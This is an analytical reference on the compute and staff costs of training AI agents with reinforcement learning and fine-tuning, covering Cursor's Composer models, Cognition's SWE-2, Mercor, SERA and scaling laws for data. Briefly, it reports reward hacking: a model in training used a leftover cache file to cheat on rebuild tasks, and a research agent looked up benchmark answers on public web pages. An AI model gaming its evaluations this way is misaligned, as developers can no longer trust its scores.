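generation GPU-hours = tokens generated / (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

training GPU-hours = 6 × active parameters × tokens trained on / (operations per second per GPU × 3,600)

Nvidia assumes 20 billion rollout tokens in an illustration of what it costs to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-parameter open-weight model. It scaled this number up from the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, which used about 1.2 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 12 billion tokens. Nvidia made the illustration to advertise its chips, and the 20 billion is not a measurement of the actual run.

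If a tenth of the model's parameters, 55 billion, are active, training on 20 billion tokens takes 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion operations per second, but Chen and colleagues' training GPUs achieved 10.5% of their maximum in one run. At that rate, training takes about 17,600 GPU-hours, which costs about $35,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Generation is much harder to price because speeds vary widely. LMSYS measured 2,808 tokens per second per GPU for K3, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. When LMSYS replayed real coding sessions with long histories, eight GPUs together wrote only 541 tokens per second, or 68 each. If Nemotron ran at K3's speeds and a GB300 cost $6 an hour, generating 20 billion tokens would cost $12,000 at the higher speed and $490,000 at the lower. Including training, the total would be about $47,000 to $525,000.

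The upper end is close to what MiniMax paid. The lower end is probably unrealistic for agents, which generate text slowly because their histories are long. Published prices per token can be even more misleading. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* lists a cost of $0.036 per million total tokens on a B300. At that rate, 20 billion tokens would cost $720. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tokens are input.

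Nvidia's assumption of 10,000 tokens per rollout is also low for software agents. At 100,000 tokens each, 1.2 million rollouts would total 120 billion tokens, six times the number in the illustration.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Kimi K2.5 into a specialist coding agent. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large amount of text, mostly code. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, more of this pretraining led to higher rewards in later reinforcement learning. Cursor then trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in the same scaffold its customers use.

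The run used GPUs in three regions and ran its sandboxes on processors in four regions. Each sandbox was a full virtual machine that could run a browser. Cursor's system can start more than 500 of them per second in each cluster. The GPUs that generated attempts did not need to be near the GPUs that did the training, because Cursor sent out only the changes to the weights after each step. For a trillion-parameter model, these changes compressed to a few gigabytes. A company can therefore combine capacity from several data centers instead of finding one large enough for the whole run.

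Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a private test based on Cursor's own coding sessions, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on that test, so much of the gain may come from the model learning to use Cursor's scaffold.

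Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. It confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Dataconomy quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot.

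The company went further with Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi model. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing used to make the model. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* interprets the page's chart as showing that Kimi K2 and the further training that produced Kimi K2.5 each accounted for 7.5%.

These shares give a rough cost. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If this was 7.5% of the total, Cursor's 85% was about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, a typical rate for pretraining, would need 24 million GPU-hours, or $47 million at $2 each. The same method gives about $25 million for Composer 2. Synopticon Research, an outside source, estimates $26 million to $35 million for Composer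 2 by similar reasoning.

All these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Reinforcement learning usually wastes more GPU time than pretraining, which would raise the cost, while Cursor's newer chips and low-precision arithmetic would lower it. It is also unclear whether the shares refer to operations or to GPU time.

Both Composer models started from Kimi K2.5, so comparing them gives some idea of what more training can buy. For roughly $20 million more by this estimate, scores rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench.

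Part of the extra effort went into finding tasks that were still hard enough. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by using a leftover cache file to work out how the deleted function had been defined.

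Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026.

### Agents for office work

Mercor, which sells training tasks written by experts, used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The model trained on 1,928 tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law, each set in a simulated company with documents, email and chat. On the 480 tasks of the APEX-Agents benchmark, which the model had not seen, its pass@1 score rose from 16.1% to 27.3%.

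The team did most of its experiments on a 35-billion-parameter model to save money. It first repaired the scaffold, where one tool for reading presentations returned no output even when it ran successfully. These repairs raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. The team then checked that a model could learn a set of 32 tasks, since a full run would be pointless otherwise. This check exposed faulty grading on tasks that required the agent to edit files.

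The final run used 12 machines to generate attempts and eight to train. If each had eight GPUs, the run used 160 GPUs, which would cost $7,680 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. Under Mercor's settings, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, or 30,848 in one pass through the set. In the smaller model's runs, the agent wrote about 18,000 tokens per attempt, and the longest attempts reached 128,000 tokens including tool output. If the larger model behaved similarly, the formulas give a cost of about $16,000 per pass at the slow generation speed used above. Hiring experts to write the tasks could easily cost more.

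Mercor's training added 10 to 12 points overall, while the best single change to its training method added 3.9. The company concluded that data matters more than the choice of algorithm. It sells data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but OpenThoughts-Agent's comparison of task sources also found large differences.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the cost of experts by generating all the tasks. The system gives each task a list of specific criteria, judges whether the answer meets each one and combines the results into a reward, because work such as a legal memo has no test suite. The starting model was GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 321 billion parameters and 18 billion active, according to HelixML's *GLM-5.3-Flash on RTX PRO 6000, Part 1* (2026). Training raised its scores on six benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points and cut the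 text it generated by 6.5%. The company advertises a price of $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5, but this is the cost of using the model, not of training it. Most of that price advantage must come from the cheap starting model, since training reduced the generated text so little.

### What Cognition gained from larger models

Cognition's first experiments used 32 H200s, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents*, a secondhand summary. By July 2026, the company was training on clusters across three continents to produce SWE-1.7, which started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that the score on Cognition's own FrontierCode benchmark rose from 30.1% to 42.3%. Because Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.7 heavily by reinforcement learning, they take the gain as evidence that improvements from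 such training don't level off early.

The company then applied the same approach to Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says it tripled the number of environments and trained the model for several levels of effort at once. The reward was

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is a penalty that depends on the effort level. With an invented penalty of 0.1 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.8, and one that costs $5 earns 0.5. The model therefore learns to spend less when a cheap attempt will do.

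Cognition says this training added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. The four it lists show gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points, less than half of SWE-1.7's gain on FrontierCode. K3 already scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a gain of 4.5 points removed more than a third of the remaining failures. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3%, up from 21.5% but far behind GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

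The number of attempts would largely determine the cost. Suppose each attempt involves 100,000 tokens, of which the model writes 20,000. At the slow generation speed and 10.5% training efficiency, GPUs for a million attempts would cost about $820,000, or $0.82 per attempt. That is more than four times DeepSWE's $0.18 but within the range forecast for Z.ai's example. Reaching Composer 2's estimated $25 million would take about 30 million attempts, not counting sandboxes or continued pretraining.

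| Trained model | Starting model | Score before and after | Compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 47.3%, then 61.7% | About three times the base model's compute; about $25 million (estimated) |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 47.3%, then 69.3% | 85% of total compute (stated); about $47 million (estimated) |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 72.7%, then 81.5% | Clusters on three continents |
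| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88.3%, then 92.8% | About $820,000 per million attempts (hypothetical) |
| Mercor's 397-billion-parameter agent | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | APEX-Agents: 16.1%, then 27.3% | 20 machines; about $16,000 per pass (estimated) |
| Ultramarine 1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Six benchmarks: average gain of 4.1 points | – |

For a company with many customers, a gain of a few benchmark points can justify the expense, especially if the model becomes cheaper to run. SWE-2 at its medium setting beat SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode and cost 81% less per task. But Moonshot released K3 less than three weeks after Cognition launched SWE-1.7, and K3 outscored SWE-1.7 on all four benchmarks even without Cognition's training.

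## Costs that published figures leave out

Published run costs leave out failed runs, staff and other project expenses. A team with donated computing may not have paid the price it quotes. Teams that develop a new recipe seem to spend roughly ten times the run cost on computing, while someone who repeats a published recipe might spend one and a half to two times the run cost. In both cases, salaries can cost more than the computing.

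### What SERA cost as a project

The $2,000 that Shen and colleagues report for SERA would pay for generating about 10,700 trajectories and training on them, at their self-hosted price. The project's three general data sets contain about 212,000 trajectories. Generating those at the team's own rate of $0.13 each would cost about $28,000. This estimate is probably too low, because a third of the trajectories came from GLM-4.6, which is more than three times as large as the model that rate is based on.

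The team also generated 46,000 to 54,000 trajectories for each of the three codebases in its specialization experiments, which adds $18,000 to $21,000. It didn't have enough computing power to train on most of them, so it used 8,000 per codebase.

Testing also cost money. The experiments covered 78 conditions, and the team evaluated each one three times. If all 234 evaluations used the full 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they took 117,000 attempts and cost about $15,000 at $0.13 each. Training the seven models behind the project's cost curve cost another $1,900, nearly as much as the headline figure.

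Together these items come to about $65,000, or 32 times the headline cost. That is about nine times the $7,200 estimated earlier for SERA's best model, which is a fairer comparison because the headline run only matched an older agent.

Part of the $65,000 paid for data that the team published for others to use, so not all of it went on finding the recipe. But the total leaves out the cost of most of the training runs. The team also used 1,036 evaluations of many different models to check line overlap against test results. If it ran all of those itself, evaluation cost closer to $68,000 than $15,000.

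The total also omits two approaches that the team abandoned. Dettmers explains that the team first trained models to search a codebase and to edit it as separate skills. With 500 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model could search almost as well as the leading models, but editing needed far more examples and took as much computing as training on the whole task at once. The team then tried the whole task and got nearly the same results with a much simpler method. This second approach still used inserted bugs, which the team dropped when it developed SERA.

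Dettmers started working on coding agents in August 2024, and the Allen Institute released SERA in January 2026. Ethan Shen, an intern who joined in February 2025, did most of the work for much of that time. At the $4,000 a week assumed earlier for an engineer, his 11 months would cost about $190,000, three times the computing cost identified above. An intern earns less than that, but the figure leaves out the other engineer and researcher, who joined later, and the two advisors.

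The computing bill could be much larger than $65,000. The team had 32 GPUs and later 96. Renting 32 for 11 months at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $515,000, whether or not the GPUs were in use.

### Donated computing, borrowed environments and extra servers

The $9,202 figure for SA-SWE-32B assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. Cao and colleagues may have paid much less, since they thank Anyscale, Amazon, Lambda and Thinking Machines Lab for computing support and 17 other organizations for gifts. Together AI, which helped train DeepSWE, rents out GPUs and presumably did not pay its own retail price. Someone without a sponsor would have to pay the market rate, so GPU-hours are a better guide to their costs than a team's actual spending.

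Both teams also saved money on environments by training on tasks from R2E-Gym, an earlier project. Neither run cost includes the work of finding those tasks and getting the old software to run. Together AI credits eight people for DeepSWE, and Cao and colleagues' paper has 15 authors. According to Together AI, two of the eight had developed R2E-Gym, another trained the model and wrote the software that spread its containers across a cluster, and three Together AI employees helped lead the project and kept the GPUs running. If the eight people worked on DeepSWE for only two weeks each, their time would cost $64,000 at the same assumed rate, more than three times the $18,360 GPU bill.

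An agent's tools can need their own GPUs. Cao and colleagues also trained a research agent that searched the web, with a second model summarizing the pages it opened. Each page request involved about 10,000 tokens. Each training iteration took 2,102 seconds when the summarizer ran on a single H200, and 592 seconds when a commercial service wrote the summaries. The final version used four GH200s for summarizing. A cost estimate based only on the GPUs that train and run the agent would leave out the summarizer and the fees for web searches.

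### How much evaluation adds

In small projects, evaluation can use far more GPU time than updating the model. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a method that alternates between improving an agent's scaffold and training its model. After each change, the team tests the agent on the same 102 command-line tasks and keeps the change only if it helps. Evaluation took 37% to 57% of the GPU time, the search for better scaffolds took 14% to 57%, and the weight updates in supervised fine-tuning took 4%. When the team used reinforcement learning instead, that stage took 63%.

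The supervised version raised the number of tasks solved by Qwen3.5-9B from 78 to 88. It took about 235 H200 GPU-hours, or $470 at $2 per GPU-hour. The weight updates would account for only about $19 of that, so a report of that cost alone would understate the total by a factor of 25. The team rejected three of the five trained versions because they did not beat the current one. The two it kept added six tasks, and a better scaffold added the other four. The $470 excludes fees for the proprietary model that suggested scaffold changes.

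Evaluation takes a smaller share of the total when training is longer. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with ten newer methods, in which a copy of the model with access to extra hints guides the one in training. It tested each method on four kinds of task with models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 132 runs took 12,124 H800 GPU-hours, or about $24,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Tests during training accounted for 12.5% of those hours.

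That total omits another 1,152 evaluations of the finished and untrained models. If each took as long as an average test during training, they would add about 660 GPU-hours, or $1,300, and bring evaluation's share to 17%. DeepSWE's published score required 16 evaluations of 500 tasks each, or 8,000 attempts, which is 8% of the number made in training.

A developer who wants to detect small improvements needs to test more often. Shen and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of evaluations per model:

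n ≈ (2σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between evaluations and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. In their experiments, σ was typically 1.2 percentage points. Detecting a one-point improvement would therefore take about six evaluations, though their own table recommends about 15. At $0.13 per attempt, one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs $65, so the bill would be $390 to $980 for each version of the model.

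Skipping tests on other benchmarks can hide a failure. CoTrace's fine-tuned model solved more of the team's 102 tasks, but the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the original scaffold, it solved an average of 18.3 out of 89 tasks, compared with 18.7 before training. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, its score in an unfamiliar scaffold fell from 34.7% before training to 24.7% after. With the scaffold CoTrace had developed for it, the fine-tuned model scored 35.0%, about the same as the original model in the unfamiliar scaffold.

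### Runs that did not produce a better agent

Some failures are visible from the first training step. In CoTrace's early reinforcement learning runs, every attempt scored zero. The team first suspected that attempts were hitting the length limit. Raising the limit reduced the share cut off from 88% to zero, but the agent still never submitted an answer, because a software fault had removed the instructions for submitting one. A submission rate of zero is a useful warning, because even a poor agent should submit some wrong answers.

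Another early sign is a high share of tasks that the model fails on every attempt. In Cao and colleagues' command-line setup, about 50 of 64 tasks went unsolved. If each step had taken 37 GPU-hours, the average for SA-SWE-32B, that setup would have wasted about $58 of the $74 spent per step. DeepSWE's developers saw the same problem when they tried training on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks, and gained little. Developers can check for it before training by running eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, which would cost about $67 at $0.13 per attempt.

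Rising rewards can also be misleading. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to operate a virtual desktop on 32 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The model's reward on those tasks rose steadily, but its score on the validation tasks hardly changed. They concluded that the tasks were too hard for the model to learn anything general. With so few tasks, the model may have learned solutions that worked only on those tasks.

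The choice of judge created a similar problem for their web research agent. Under the judge used in training, the agent's score rose from 12.6% to 18.8%. Under a stricter judge, it rose from 9.2% to between 10.2% and 11.0%, so most of the apparent gain disappeared. On another benchmark, the agent sometimes found the answers on public web pages, which inflated its score until the team blocked those sites.

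In the same project, training suffered when the servers that summarized web pages could not keep up. Requests timed out, and attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Performance dropped suddenly around iteration 30 and took about three iterations to recover. The researchers recommend providing enough server capacity and excluding abnormal attempts from training.

Other runs stall. DeepSWE's developers tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that they had first fine-tuned on transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. None had improved after 100 iterations. If each iteration used as many GPU-hours as a step of the final run, the four attempts took about 18,400 GPU-hours and cost about $36,700, twice as much as the successful run. The fine-tuned models were only slightly worse than an existing agent that scored 40.2%, so they may already have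 been close to the 42.2% that DeepSWE reached. Together AI also reports little improvement from training the model with its reasoning turned off.

A method that worked on one model can fail on its successor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two generations of Qwen on SWE-smith data and tested them with a 32,000-token context. The fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model scored 32.6%, but the fine-tuned Qwen 3 model scored 25.6%, barely above its 24.4% before fine-tuning. Generating the 4,776 trajectories in one of their Qwen 3 tests and training on them would cost about $2,500. The failure is obvious only if the developer also tests the model without fine-tuning under the same conditions.

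In Zhong and colleagues' study, 16 of the 132 reinforcement learning runs ended with a validation score below 5, and nine finished at least 20 points below their peak. Two did both, so 23 runs, or 17%, had at least one of these problems. One of the 23 produced a working agent that looked broken because of the test setting. It answered only 1% of search questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token, but 33% when it chose partly at random.

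Five of the failed runs trained agents to use a simulated online shop. In the last 20 training steps, these agents never succeeded and used almost all of their 15 allowed actions on every attempt. Most of the 16 low-scoring runs showed no numerical errors in their updates, so software that checks only for such errors would have missed those runs.

It is hard to know when to stop a bad run. One agent in a household simulation solved 60% of its validation tasks at step 35 but no more than 4.3% from steps 45 to 70. A developer might reasonably have ended the run there to save money, but the agent recovered to 79.3% by step 100. Another agent peaked at 85.0% at step 60 and finished at 51.4%. Testing the agent regularly and saving copies would let the developer return to the better version, although both add to the cost.

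Repeating a published recipe also takes some preliminary work. SpeedyLabsAI's *SA-SWE-32B* is an independent attempt to reproduce Cao and colleagues' agent. The published versions come from early training steps, such as 5 and 10, and behave much like the untrained model. SpeedyLabsAI released them to show that the pipeline works, and keeps a journal of every failure and fix. The original run took 125 steps, so the lack of improvement after ten does not mean the recipe has failed. Ten steps at the original rate would cost about $740.

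### From run cost to project cost

The table compares run costs with the identifiable computing for each project. All dollar figures are calculated or estimated at about $2 per GPU-hour and exclude staff costs.

| Project | Run cost | Identified project computing | Ratio | Extra work counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, headline run | $2,000 | About $65,000 | 32 | Data generation, 234 evaluations, seven training runs |
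| SERA, best model | $7,200 | About $65,000 | 9 | As above |
| DeepSWE | $18,360 | At least $55,000 | 3 | Four stalled runs |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | $19,000 to $26,000 | $174,000 to $181,000 | 7 to 9 | Comparison of 95 task sources |
| Household agent, 9 billion parameters | $423 | $4,513 | 11 | Trying all 11 training methods |

The OpenThoughts-Agent estimate includes $30,400 to train a model on each of the 95 sources and about $124,000 to generate the 950,000 trajectories at SERA's rate. The household agent is a hypothetical case, based on Zhong and colleagues' results, in which a developer tries all 11 methods on the largest model and keeps the best agent. That agent solved 89.6% of the tasks, compared with 62.7% for the one trained with GRPO. Its training method scored zero on the shopping tasks with a smaller model, so the developer could not safely have chosen it in advance.

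For a first attempt, a ratio of about 10 is a reasonable estimate, though anything from 3 to 30 is plausible. DeepSWE's ratio is low partly because it includes only the failed runs whose length is known. The ratio is probably lower for the largest company runs, because a $25 million run is too expensive to repeat ten times. Mercor, for example, did most of its experiments on a model less than a tenth the size of its final one.

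There is less direct evidence about repeating a recipe. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 1 of the 12 runs with GRPO, the established method, failed, compared with 22 of the 120 runs with newer methods. A failed run here is one that ended with a score below 5 or at least 20 points below its peak. At those rates, a developer would need an average of 1.1 to 1.2 runs to get one success. Evaluation adds 8% to 17% of the run cost, and a short pilot like SpeedyLabsAI's adds about 8%, which brings the total to roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times the run cost. Budgeting 1.5 to 2 times the run cost leaves some room for debugging, but a single full-length failure would push the total above twice the run cost.

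This lower ratio applies only if the developer keeps the same starting model, data and scaffold. A developer converting a newly released question-answering model into an agent could borrow a recipe, but would not know whether it suited that model. The SWE-smith result on Qwen 3 suggests that some experiments would fail, so the ratio would fall between the one for repeating a recipe and the one for developing it.

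By these ratios, repeating the SA-SWE-32B run would cost about $14,000 to $18,000 in computing, and developing a similar model from scratch would cost about $92,000. Four weeks of an engineer's time would add $16,000 at the assumed rate, roughly doubling the cost of repeating the run.

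## How fast cost rises with the score sought

The cost of training an agent rises much faster than its score. The clearest evidence comes from SERA, because Shen and colleagues trained the same model on seven data sets of increasing size and published the cost and score of each run. At the rate they measured, gaining 10 points on SWE-bench Verified costs about 18 times as much. Estimates of the cost of reaching scores beyond those they measured differ widely, even within the paper.

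### Seven runs of one recipe

All seven runs fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air. The costs in the table cover data and training at the self-hosted price of $0.187 per trajectory. Each score is the average of three evaluations with a 32,000-token context. The last column is calculated from the differences between neighboring rows, and its first entry starts from the untrained model's score of 24.4%.

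| Trajectories | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% | $8 |
| 750 | $140 | 36.4% | $22 |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% | $57 |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% | $350 |
| 4,200 | $784 | 41.8% | $105 |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% | $272 |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% | $617 |

Between the first run and the last, spending doubled a little more than five times and the score rose by 13.1 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling. A straight line fitted to all seven runs, with cost on a logarithmic scale, gives 2.4 points per doubling. At that rate, each additional point costs about a third of what the developer has already spent, so a developer who has spent $75 would need another $25, and one who has spent $3,000 would need another $1,000.

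This rate does not depend on the price of GPUs, because a price rise increases every cost in the table by the same percentage.

The individual steps are less regular than the overall trend. Raising spending from $280 to $560 added only 0.8 points, which is within the noise. At $784, the three evaluations scored 40.6%, 45.8% and 39.0%. The best of these equals the lowest of the three scores at $2,987, so a developer who evaluated each model once could have concluded that spending almost four times as much did not improve the score.

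The type of data may also have changed along the curve. Shen and colleagues had about 7,400 trajectories that fit within the model's context, so the largest set probably includes some that they cut short. In a separate test with 3,000 trajectories, the model scored 40.6% after training on complete trajectories, 43.0% on ones missing only their last few steps, and 37.5% on a random selection of cut trajectories. Choosing the better kind of cut trajectory costs almost nothing and added 5.5 points, more than the gain from doubling spending twice.

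### Predicting the cost of a higher score

To estimate the cost of scores they had not reached, Shen and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

y = c − a·x^(−b)

where y is the score and x is the cost in thousands of dollars. The ceiling c is the score that the model would approach with unlimited spending. The number a is the distance below the ceiling at a cost of $1,000, and b determines how quickly that distance shrinks. Solving for the cost of a target score y* gives

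x* = (a / (c − y*))^(1/b)

Their fitted ceiling is about 70%. Refitting the seven runs with c fixed at 70 gives a ≈ 27.1 and b ≈ 0.116. For a target of 50%, the score of Devstral-Small-2 with the same context length, the estimated cost is (27.1/20)^8.6 thousand dollars, or about $14,000. Because of the power of 8.6, changing the fraction by 1% changes the cost by about 9%.

Shen and colleagues give several estimates of the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2. Their introduction gives $9,000. One appendix gives $15,000 with a self-hosted teacher, or $7,000 through an API. Another gives $47,000 and $23,000 for the same two options, and $6,000 with the stronger teacher GLM-4.6. Using the API roughly halves the cost in both appendices, but that does not explain why one self-hosted estimate is three times the other.

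A different ceiling could explain it. The table shows what three curves fitted to the same seven runs predict.

| Assumed curve | Largest miss on the seven runs | Cost of 50% | Cost of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no ceiling | 1.0 points | $8,400 | $154,000 |
| Ceiling at 70% | 1.3 points | $14,000 | $5.3 million |
| Ceiling at 55% | 1.6 points | $35,000 | Impossible |

Lowering the ceiling to 54% raises the cost of reaching 50% to about $45,000, close to the higher published estimate. The seven runs are not enough to determine which curve is right, because all three curves pass within 1.7 points of every measurement, and the standard deviation between evaluations was as high as 3.6 points. The cost estimates for 50% differ by a factor of four, even though that score is only 3.4 points above the last run. For 60%, the lowest estimate is about the price of a car, while the curve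 with the 54% ceiling never reaches that score at any cost.

The 70% ceiling is doubtful because a student rarely does much better than its teacher, and GLM-4.5-Air scored only 50.5%. Its students leveled off at large data sizes, while those of GLM-4.6 kept improving. A curve fitted to the early gains of GLM-4.5-Air's students would miss the slowdown.

A developer who wants a higher score may therefore need a different teacher instead of more data. With GLM-4.6 as the teacher, 16,000 trajectories gave a score of 47.1% for about $2,700, not counting first attempts. SERA's best model scored 49.5% for about $4,300, also not counting first attempts. That score is already within noise of Devstral-Small-2's, so the lowest published prediction is the most believable.

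Larger projects give some support to the general trend. Zeng and colleagues found that their model's score showed no sign of leveling off at 8,209 trajectories. CoderForge reached 59.4% for an estimated $142,000, close to the cost the straight line predicts for 60%. But CoderForge used a stronger teacher and a longer context, so the match is partly a coincidence.

### Is SERA 26 or 57 times cheaper?

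Shen and colleagues claim that SERA costs 26 times less than reinforcement learning and 57 times less than earlier synthetic data methods for equal performance. They repeat both figures in the abstract of the conference version. The arithmetic is sound, but each figure reflects several differences between the projects.

The cost ratio of 26 compares SA-SWE-32B, which scored 39.4% after $9,202 of reinforcement learning, with SERA's fitted curve, which reaches that score at $352. The cheapest actual SERA run to reach it scored 39.7% and cost $560, which lowers the ratio to 16. The curve is so flat that an error of 1.2 points in a score, the typical standard deviation in these experiments, changes the estimated cost by about 40%, and the ratio changes with it.

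Shen and colleagues estimate that SERA matches DeepSWE at 9.6 times lower cost. By the same method, the ratio is at least 13, because their own $1,382 run scored 44.0%.

Both ratios assume a suitable teacher, which reinforcement learning does not need. The scores also come from different scaffolds and context lengths.

The figure of 57 is the ratio of SWE-smith's cost to SERA's for the same score. SWE-smith's model scored 32.6% for $3,395, and SERA's curve reaches that score at $60, or about 320 trajectories. The $60 is extrapolated, because SERA was never trained on so few trajectories. Its cheapest run cost $75 and scored 33.5%, so the ratio between actual runs is 45.

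SWE-smith's 32.6% also came from a different teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an older starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. Shen and colleagues ran fairer comparisons, in which every model started from Qwen3-32B:

| Data | Teacher | Trajectories | Context | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 32,000 | 25.3% |
| SERA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 32,000 | 30.0% |
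| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,933 | 32,000 | 38.5% |
| BugPilot's base mixture | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5,819 | 64,000 | 49.9% |
| SERA | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5,319 | 64,000 | 48.5% |

With the same teacher, SERA's method beat SWE-smith's by 4.7 points. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher added another 8.5 points, although the two models score similarly. GLM-4.5-Air was also far cheaper to run. Most of the claimed advantage over SWE-smith therefore comes from the teacher. SERA's method did not improve on BugPilot's mixture of real and synthetic bugs, but it used 9% fewer trajectories and needed no tests.

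### More environments, tasks or attempts

SERA's curve varies only the number of trajectories, but a developer using reinforcement learning has to choose what to spend more on. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured three options separately, in experiments that used about 61,000 H100-hours, or $122,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

They use "environment" more narrowly than the rest of this reference, to mean the software, tools and checking method that many tasks can share. For a coding agent, a new issue in the same project is a new task, while a project with different tools or a different test program is a new environment. The third quantity is the number of attempts the agent makes at each task.

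The team converts the success rate p into a loss, as researchers do when they study pretraining:

L = −log(p)

A success rate of 30% gives a loss of 1.20, and 50% gives 0.69. A perfect agent would have a loss of zero. For each quantity D, they then fit

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

where K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however much D increases. They estimate it at 0.10, which corresponds to a success rate of about 90%. The rest of the loss is reducible, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls. For Qwen3-8B on math problems with a Python tool, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts.

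Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of a quantity, which is 5.4 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks or 545 times as many attempts. For an agent that starts at 30%, this would raise the success rate to about 52%. The figure for attempts is very uncertain because the exponent is so small, and its stated margin of ±0.02 gives a range of about 200 to 2,200 times as many. For software tasks the exponents were slightly lower, at 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts.

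The order makes intuitive sense, because a tenth attempt at a familiar task mostly repeats what the first nine showed. A new task gives the agent a new goal, and a new environment requires it to handle different tools and responses. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject that He and colleagues tried.

The size of these effects is much less certain. In a preliminary test, going from 128 environments to 256 raised the success rate from 30.4% to 31.2%, whereas the fitted law implies a rise to about 40%. In the same test, each doubling of environments or of tasks added 1.1 points on average, and each doubling of attempts added 1.5. These gains do not follow the order of the exponents either. He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, not their values, and the multiples of 5, 14 and 545 deserve at least as much caution.

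A simpler experiment, which does not rely on a fitted curve, gives better evidence that variety matters. The team trained a software agent on 64 environments in every run and kept the amount of computing constant. When all 64 were variants of a single code repository, the agent solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Verified. When they came from eight repositories with eight variants each, it solved 26.1%. None of the benchmark's projects appeared in training. The eight-point gain took no extra GPU time, although someone had to prepare seven more repositories.

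### Dividing the budget

He and colleagues combine the three laws with prices to find the best way to divide a budget. They estimate that generating an environment costs about $4.10, a task $0.18 and an attempt $0.02. In their best split, the number of environments grows with the total budget C as C^0.34, tasks as C^0.27, attempts as C^0.13 and model size as C^0.26.

The researchers tested the recipe by training Qwen3-14B with a larger budget than any they had used to fit it. The recipe called for about 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts, and the agent reached 51.3%. With the same budget, it reached 42.9% when almost all of the budget went to repeated attempts and 47.3% when they split the data budget equally. They estimate that the recipe saves 30% to 40% of the compute needed to reach a given score.

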